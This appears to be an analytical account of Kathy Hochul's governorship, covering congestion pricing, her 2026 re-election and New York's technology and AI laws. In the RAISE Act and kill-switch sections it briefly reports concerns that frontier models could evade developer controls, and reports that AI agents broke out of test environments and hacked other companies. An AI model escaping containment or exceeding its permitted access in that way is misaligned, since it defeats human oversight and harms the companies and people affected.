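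In November 2024, after the election, Hochul revived the toll at $9, and it began on January 5, 2025. The delay of about six months cost the MTA roughly $500 million, based on the revenue it had originally expected. The lower toll also brings in less each year at first, but it is scheduled to rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031.

House races are the most likely explanation for Hochul's decision to pause the toll that June, though there is no direct proof. Democrats were trying to win seats in suburbs where many commuters would have paid it. The reasons she gave do not explain the timing well, because the $15 toll had been public for months and neither prices nor the city's recovery had changed suddenly. The timing of the toll's return is weaker evidence, because Trump had promised to stop the program and she needed to start it before he took office on January 20.

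### The 2026 election

Hochul looked vulnerable to a primary challenge after 2022. Delgado, her lieutenant governor, repeatedly took positions before she did. In 2024 he called on President Joe Biden to end his re-election campaign while Hochul still supported it. In June 2025 he announced he would run against her.

Delgado's campaign never won enough support on the left. Hochul had endorsed Mamdani for mayor in September 2025, and in February 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez endorsed her. Neither the state Democratic Party nor the Working Families Party backed Delgado, and he withdrew on February 10, more than four months before the primary.

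In 2025 the legislature abolished the separate primary for lieutenant governor, so candidates for governor now choose their running mates. Hochul chose Adrienne Adams, a former speaker of the New York City Council.

The Republican nominee, Bruce Blakeman, had Trump's endorsement and campaigned on crime and illegal immigration. Hochul's advertisements promoted the school meals, the rebate checks and a moratorium on building data centers, and often showed Blakeman saying he would "never be disloyal" to Trump. She signed AI laws during the campaign. In May she had signed a law banning law enforcement officers, including federal immigration agents, from wearing masks in public. The Department of Homeland Security said its agents would not comply.

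Hochul has 3,673,133 votes to Blakeman's 2,458,935 in the latest count. She increased her share of the vote in all 62 counties and won eight that she had lost in 2022, including Blakeman's own county.

| Election | Democrat | Republican | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cuomo, 59.6% | Molinaro, 36.2% | 23.4 |
| 2022 | Hochul, 53.1% | Zeldin, 46.7% | 6.4 |
| 2026 | Hochul, 59.8% | Blakeman, 40.0% | 19.8 |

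### A mandate for what?

Three days after the election, Hochul said voters wanted her to keep working on affordability, housing, energy, climate and childcare. Lewis (2026), in *Kathy Hochul won in a landslide*, described her as offering few specific policies for the coming year.

The main dispute is over taxes. Grace Mausser, cochair of the New York City Democratic Socialists of America, told Campbell that Mamdani's support had helped Hochul, and pointed to higher turnout in parts of Brooklyn and Queens that had backed him. She wants Hochul to raise taxes on the rich, and said polls show broad support for doing so. Liz Benjamin, a consultant, read the result as support for Hochul's moderate way of governing. The Newsday editorial *With LI's backing, Hochul has momentum for bold agenda* (2026) also credited her appeal to suburban moderates. It argued that the state had enough money to avoid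 raising income taxes, and praised her for encouraging housing without overriding local zoning.

Hochul's lead grew by about 836,000 votes from 2022, while only about 233,000 more people voted for governor. Even if every additional voter had chosen her, that would explain little more than a quarter of the increase, so the vote totals do not support the idea that new left-wing voters produced the landslide. Blakeman received about 304,000 fewer votes than Zeldin, so Hochul probably won over some of Zeldin's voters while others stayed home. Mamdani may still have helped by persuading regular voters on the left to support her.

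But the result does not clearly show support for moderation either. Christina Greer, a political scientist at Fordham University, questioned whether people had voted for Hochul or against Trump. In an October Marist poll, 47 percent of likely voters said their vote for Congress was mainly a vote against Trump, and only 18 percent said it was mainly a vote for him. The question did not cover the governor's race, but many people probably voted for the same party in both. Cuomo won by an even larger margin in the previous midterm under Trump.

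Polls taken in the same week disagree about Hochul's popularity. Marist found that 41 percent of likely voters viewed her favorably and 51 percent unfavorably, while Siena put her favorable rating at 51 percent. Compared with her share of the vote, these figures suggest that at least one in seven of her voters, and perhaps three in ten, did not view her favorably. Trump was probably the biggest reason for her recovery since 2022. The election result gives her more power to pursue her policies, but it does not show that voters chose a side on taxes.

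### Principle or electoral pressure?

Patricia Canzoneri-Fitzpatrick, a Republican state senator from Long Island, told Newsday that Hochul lets politics decide her positions and changes them to please the left or the right. The senator's main example was congestion pricing. Jay Jacobs, the state Democratic chairman, replied that a politician's responsibilities grow with her constituency, and that a representative should keep her principles but also pay attention to what voters think.

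Jacobs's argument works best for Hochul's earlier reversals on guns and on driver's licenses for immigrants without legal status. She made both when she moved to statewide politics and has not changed back, so whatever her motives, voters who supported her for the new positions got what she had promised. As governor, she signed laws in 2022 that raised the minimum age for buying a semiautomatic rifle and banned handguns from many public places.

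The argument does not work for congestion pricing, because Hochul represented the same state in June 2024 as in November and the case for the toll had hardly changed. Her move away from overriding local zoning is harder to judge. It helped her on Long Island, where she narrowly won both counties in 2026, but the legislature had already rejected her original plan.

She has also held some positions under heavy pressure. She kept supporting LaSalle after much of her party turned against him, and in December 2023 she vetoed a union-backed ban on non-compete agreements, which stop workers from joining a rival employer. During a nurses' strike in New York City in January 2026, while she was seeking re-election, she issued an order letting hospitals bring in replacement staff and extended it several times as nurses protested at her office. In most of these cases the pressure came from the left or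 from unions, and she has also resisted it on income taxes.

The record therefore supports a narrower criticism than the senator's. Hochul is most likely to retreat when a policy visibly burdens suburban voters, and much less likely to retreat when the demand comes from her party's left.

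## Technology and AI policy as governor, 2022 to 2026

Hochul signed several of her most important technology laws only after lawmakers agreed to change the bills they had passed. She has been more willing to accept strict rules when they protect children. In 2026, she also acted against data centers on her own authority.

### Chapter amendments and the repair law

A governor of New York can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot rewrite it. Legislators pass many bills in June, just before they go home, and the governor might not act on some of them until December. A veto then would force the sponsors to start again the next year. The governor can use this pressure to negotiate a chapter amendment, in which she signs the bill as passed and legislative leaders agree to pass a second law changing it when they return.

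The Digital Fair Repair Act was an early example. The legislature passed it almost unanimously in June 2022. It required makers of phones, laptops and other electronics to offer owners and independent shops the parts, tools and manuals that they gave their authorized repairers. Hochul signed it on December 28, 2022, with changes that:

- limited it to devices first made and sold from July 2023 on
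- excluded equipment sold only to businesses and governments
- let makers supply assemblies of parts instead of single components where a bad repair might injure someone
- removed a duty to provide passwords or codes for getting past security locks.

Hochul said the original bill could have put people's safety and security at risk. Manufacturers had lobbied for changes. Louis Rossmann, a repair shop owner who had campaigned for the bill, said she had made it useless. Other repair advocates were disappointed but welcomed the first state law of its kind for consumer electronics. Her security argument was reasonable for the codes, which could help thieves unlock stolen phones, but it does not explain why she left out every device New Yorkers already owned.

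She used the same method to significantly narrow a 2024 law on automated decisions by state agencies, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Governor Signs Four AI-Related Bills; Vetoes Health Data Privacy Bill*.

### Cryptocurrency mining and Empire AI

On November 22, 2022, two weeks after her first election as governor, Hochul signed a law that stopped the state for two years from issuing new air permits to fossil fuel plants that power cryptocurrency mining on the same site. Mining Bitcoin and similar currencies takes a lot of electricity because large numbers of computers compete to solve puzzles, and some miners had bought old power plants in upstate New York to supply it. The law's main purpose was to limit pollution, and it also ordered a study of the industry's environmental effects. The pause did not apply to miners who bought power from the grid. Hochul again combined a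 permit pause with a study in 2026.

Hochul proposed Empire AI in her January 2024 State of the State address, and the legislature funded it that April. It is a consortium of universities and research institutions that share a computing center at the University at Buffalo, because few universities can afford the computers that large AI companies use. Under the initial $400 million plan, the state would provide up to $275 million, and the members and private donors would provide the rest. The program was meant to support research and, like the Micron deal, to bring technology jobs upstate.

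### Social media and AI companions

On June 20, 2024, Hochul signed the SAFE for Kids Act, which bars platforms from showing "addictive feeds" to anyone under 18 without a parent's consent. These feeds are streams of posts that a platform selects using data about the user. Minors can still see posts from accounts they choose to follow. Platforms also need a parent's consent to send minors notifications about the feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Platforms face fines of up to $5,000 per violation. The restrictions take effect 180 days after the attorney general completes the rules.

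In 2025 she extended the effort to AI through the state budget, which also contained the school phone restrictions. Companies that offer AI companions, chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners, now have to tell users that they are not talking to a human and refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis hotline. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) reported that the budget also made it a crime to use AI to generate sexual content with a minor's likeness. In a statement WSHU (2025) quoted that November, Hochul said young people who turned to AI for friendship without adequate safety standards might be at risk of "poor social development and dire outcomes".

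That December she signed a law requiring social media platforms with addictive feeds, autoplay or infinite scrolling to show children warning labels, according to 607NewsNow's *Hochul signs legislation requiring warning labels for children on social media platforms*.

### The RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, covers companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general AI models. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, worried that people could use such models to carry out devastating cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that the models might get around their developers' controls.

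The legislature passed the bill on June 12, 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing unsafe models and required them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines would have been capped at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeated violations.

Technology companies lobbied Hochul to weaken the RAISE Act. They mainly argued that states should have uniform rules so the industry would know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. California had enacted its own law, SB 53, in September, after AI developers won significant changes to it. Hochul proposed replacing the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* describes an initial stalemate in which she treated this as her best offer and legislators rejected it.

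The bill reached Hochul's desk on December 9. Two days later, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. According to Government Technology's *New York's New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*, the order created a task force to challenge those laws in court, and states that did not comply could lose federal money for broadband. Hochul and the sponsors reached a deal the following week, and she signed the bill on December 19.

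The sponsors won back several points. Hochul's proposal had given companies 15 days to report an incident and required them to report only incidents that had definitely occurred. The deal restored the 72-hour deadline and covers incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred. It requires companies to describe their safety measures in more detail than California does, and it created an AI oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. But the sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models, and the maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

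From January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, register with the state, assess catastrophic risks every quarter and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue companies that fail to report or make false statements.

### The case for and against her changes

In her approval message, Hochul wrote that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes the message at length. The message lists the 72-hour deadline among the clarifications she had agreed with the legislature, although the legislature's bill already had that deadline and her own proposal would have extended it to 15 days.

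The case for more specific rules was reasonable. Experts disagree about when a model is too dangerous to release, and a company could have challenged a ban that relied on a vague standard. Hochul also said that matching California created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act. Similar laws in two large states may be harder for Washington to override than an unusual law in one state.

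Most of these duties concern planning and disclosure, so a company can usually satisfy both states by following the stricter rule, which weakens the argument for uniformity. The final law already differs from California's on reporting deadlines, and Hochul presented that difference as a strength.

Her changes also left gaps in the law's coverage. The original bill would have used the cost of computation to decide which developers it covered. The final law uses revenue, which leaves out startups that have raised billions of dollars but sell little, and probably some Chinese developers. She also lowered the fines. A $3 million fine is less than 0.6 percent of any covered developer's annual revenue, while $30 million could have been as much as 6 percent.

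The loss of the release ban matters most, because a company that has published its framework and filed its reports can still release a model it has reason to think is dangerous. Despite Trump's threat, Hochul signed a law aimed at catastrophic risk, but she gave up the only provision that could have stopped a release.

The sponsors nevertheless called the result a victory. Gounardes said it was the strongest law in the country, and Bores said it proved that California's law was only a first step. Both had an interest in praising a deal they had negotiated, but the law is stronger than the version Hochul first offered them.

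In the same weeks, Hochul signed one bill requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers and another requiring consent before a production recreates a dead performer's voice or likeness. She vetoed a health privacy bill that technology companies had called unworkable. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) described these decisions as part of her "long practice of walking a narrow line" between what unions and other progressive groups support and what industry wants.

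### Data centers and household bills

Hochul's most restrictive decision on the AI industry was mainly about electricity bills. By May 2026, companies had requested connections to the state's grid for data centers needing nearly 12 gigawatts of power, with more than 8 gigawatts of that requested in 2025. Residents feared they would have to pay for new power lines and plants. Early in 2026, Hochul told state regulators to plan how to make data centers pay more for their energy or supply their own.

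On June 4 the legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would pause permits for large data centers for a year and set permanent rules for them. Before deciding on the bill, Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, imposing the country's first statewide moratorium on large data centers. Her staff said the bill was complicated and she wanted to act sooner (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). At the signing she said that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*).

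| | Executive Order 62 | Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since July 14 | Awaiting her decision |
| Size of data center paused | 50 megawatts and up | 20 megawatts and up |
| What it pauses | State environmental permits | New permits |
| Length | Up to a year, during a state review | One year |
| Projects that can continue | Those whose applications the state had already found complete | Those already under construction |
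| Electricity costs | Regulators consider new charges | New class of electricity rates |
| Labor and local benefits | Guidance for local negotiations | Required labor standards and local investment |

A project at the 50-megawatt threshold is still very large, since that much power could supply tens of thousands of homes. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) adds that local governments can keep issuing their own permits. Both the order and the bill exempt facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI.

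The difference between the 20- and 50-megawatt thresholds may matter less than it appears. New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026) reports that 28 large data centers were waiting to connect to the grid, with a total demand of 9,682 megawatts. Their average demand, almost 350 megawatts, is far above both thresholds. The bill is stricter mainly because its rules on rates, labor and local investment would remain after the pause. It would also cover projects that had complete applications in July but had not started building.

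Earthjustice, an environmental law group, welcomed the order but continued to ask Hochul to sign the bill. Earthjustice (2026) said that data centers had to pay for their own energy and that regulators would still have to write many of the binding rules. *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026), an article by Bisnow, which covers commercial real estate, put the lost or delayed investment at $10 billion, though a pause of up to a year need not cancel all those projects.

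Hochul made the moratorium a key part of her campaign when polls showed voters were deeply skeptical of data centers. The order let her campaign on the issue without yet accepting the permanent rules that technology companies opposed. But her instructions to regulators earlier in the year suggest that her concern about utility bills was not just a campaign theme.

Hochul has not yet acted on the legislature's bill. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, and could again ask for a chapter amendment. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at a rally on December 2, and that many upstate residents and environmental advocates want Hochul to sign it.

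### The oversight office and the "kill switch"

On the day she signed the data center order, Hochul announced the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will carry out the RAISE Act. The office will publish annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the act. On September 21 she named its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. As deputy director, he will oversee the law's implementation.

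At the same news conference, Hochul said the state could look into requiring an AI "kill switch", a way to shut down a model in an emergency. AI agents had recently broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, and that month executives of several major AI companies had called for an industrywide slowdown. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and two members of Congress had also proposed a kill switch. The bill in Congress would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or fully shut down their systems (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

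Edwards (2026), in *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI*, called the news conference "a significant about-face" for a governor who had weakened the RAISE Act the year before. Her tone had changed. She said that AI was "changing at warp speed" and that the state had to try to get ahead of it. A power to shut down models would also go further than the release ban she had removed. However, she promised only to explore the idea, six weeks before an election.

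Hochul has been more consistent in criticizing the federal government. When she signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI". In September she called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions". Trump has called the worst predictions about AI a "hoax" and warned that too much regulation would help China. A White House official replied to Hochul that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". Hochul had also cited the value of common rules to justify copying California, but unlike the White House, she thinks states should write those rules when Congress does not.

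On November 10, a week after her re-election, Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. Its researchers will examine whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated, and can produce dangerous results or compromise privacy, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. This work could bear on both catastrophic risk and consumer protection.

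### Chatbots, accuracy warnings and toys

On October 27, a week before the election, Hochul signed a much stricter law on chatbots and children than the one in the 2025 budget. Gioino (2026), in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, describes its terms. For users under 18, chatbots may not:

- pretend to be a real person or claim to have human emotions
- claim a romantic, personal or professional relationship with the child
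- use flattery designed to keep the child engaged
- encourage self-harm, eating disorders or drug use
- urge the child to keep secrets from parents
- produce sexually explicit content.

The same limits apply to any user whose age the company has not confirmed, so adults must prove their age to use a chatbot without the limits. Companies must offer at least one way to prove age that does not rely only on a government ID, and must delete the age data after using it. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and the state can order a company to destroy data it collected illegally and any AI models trained on it.

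Hochul's office justified the law with a Common Sense Media survey that found 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion and 52 percent did so at least a few times a month. The figures show how common the products are but do not measure harm. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for regulation of large technology companies, had urged Hochul in June to sign the bill without changes. The law includes the main prohibitions the group listed at the time.

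The same day, she signed a law requiring new internet-connected baby monitors to have security features that stop strangers from watching or listening, and a label warning parents that the device is online.

After the election she vetoed a much milder AI bill, which would have required every generative AI service to display a notice that its output "may be inaccurate". Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Gonzalez had introduced it after Meta's chatbot invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. The legislature passed it almost unanimously. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied Hochul on it (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

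In a veto statement dated November 20, Hochul said she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI". But she objected that the bill covered all generative AI regardless of context, including artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and might violate federal protections for free speech. A warning about accuracy makes little sense on a tool for writing fiction or making films, but the practical burden would have been small because ChatGPT and some other services already display one. Hochul had also accepted required notices on AI companions and social media, so she objected more to the bill's breadth than to warnings in general. Vanel said he hoped to agree on a narrower version with her in 2027.

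On November 24, at a toy store in Harlem, Hochul signed a five-year ban on toys with built-in, internet-connected AI chatbots. The ban covers talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots, according to *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (King, 2026). *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Hochul said some of these toys were "saying harmful things, planting ideas" and talking to children in explicit terms. Companies may not make, distribute or sell the toys in New York, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day. The ban starts after the holiday shopping season, so stores can still sell the toys this Christmas.
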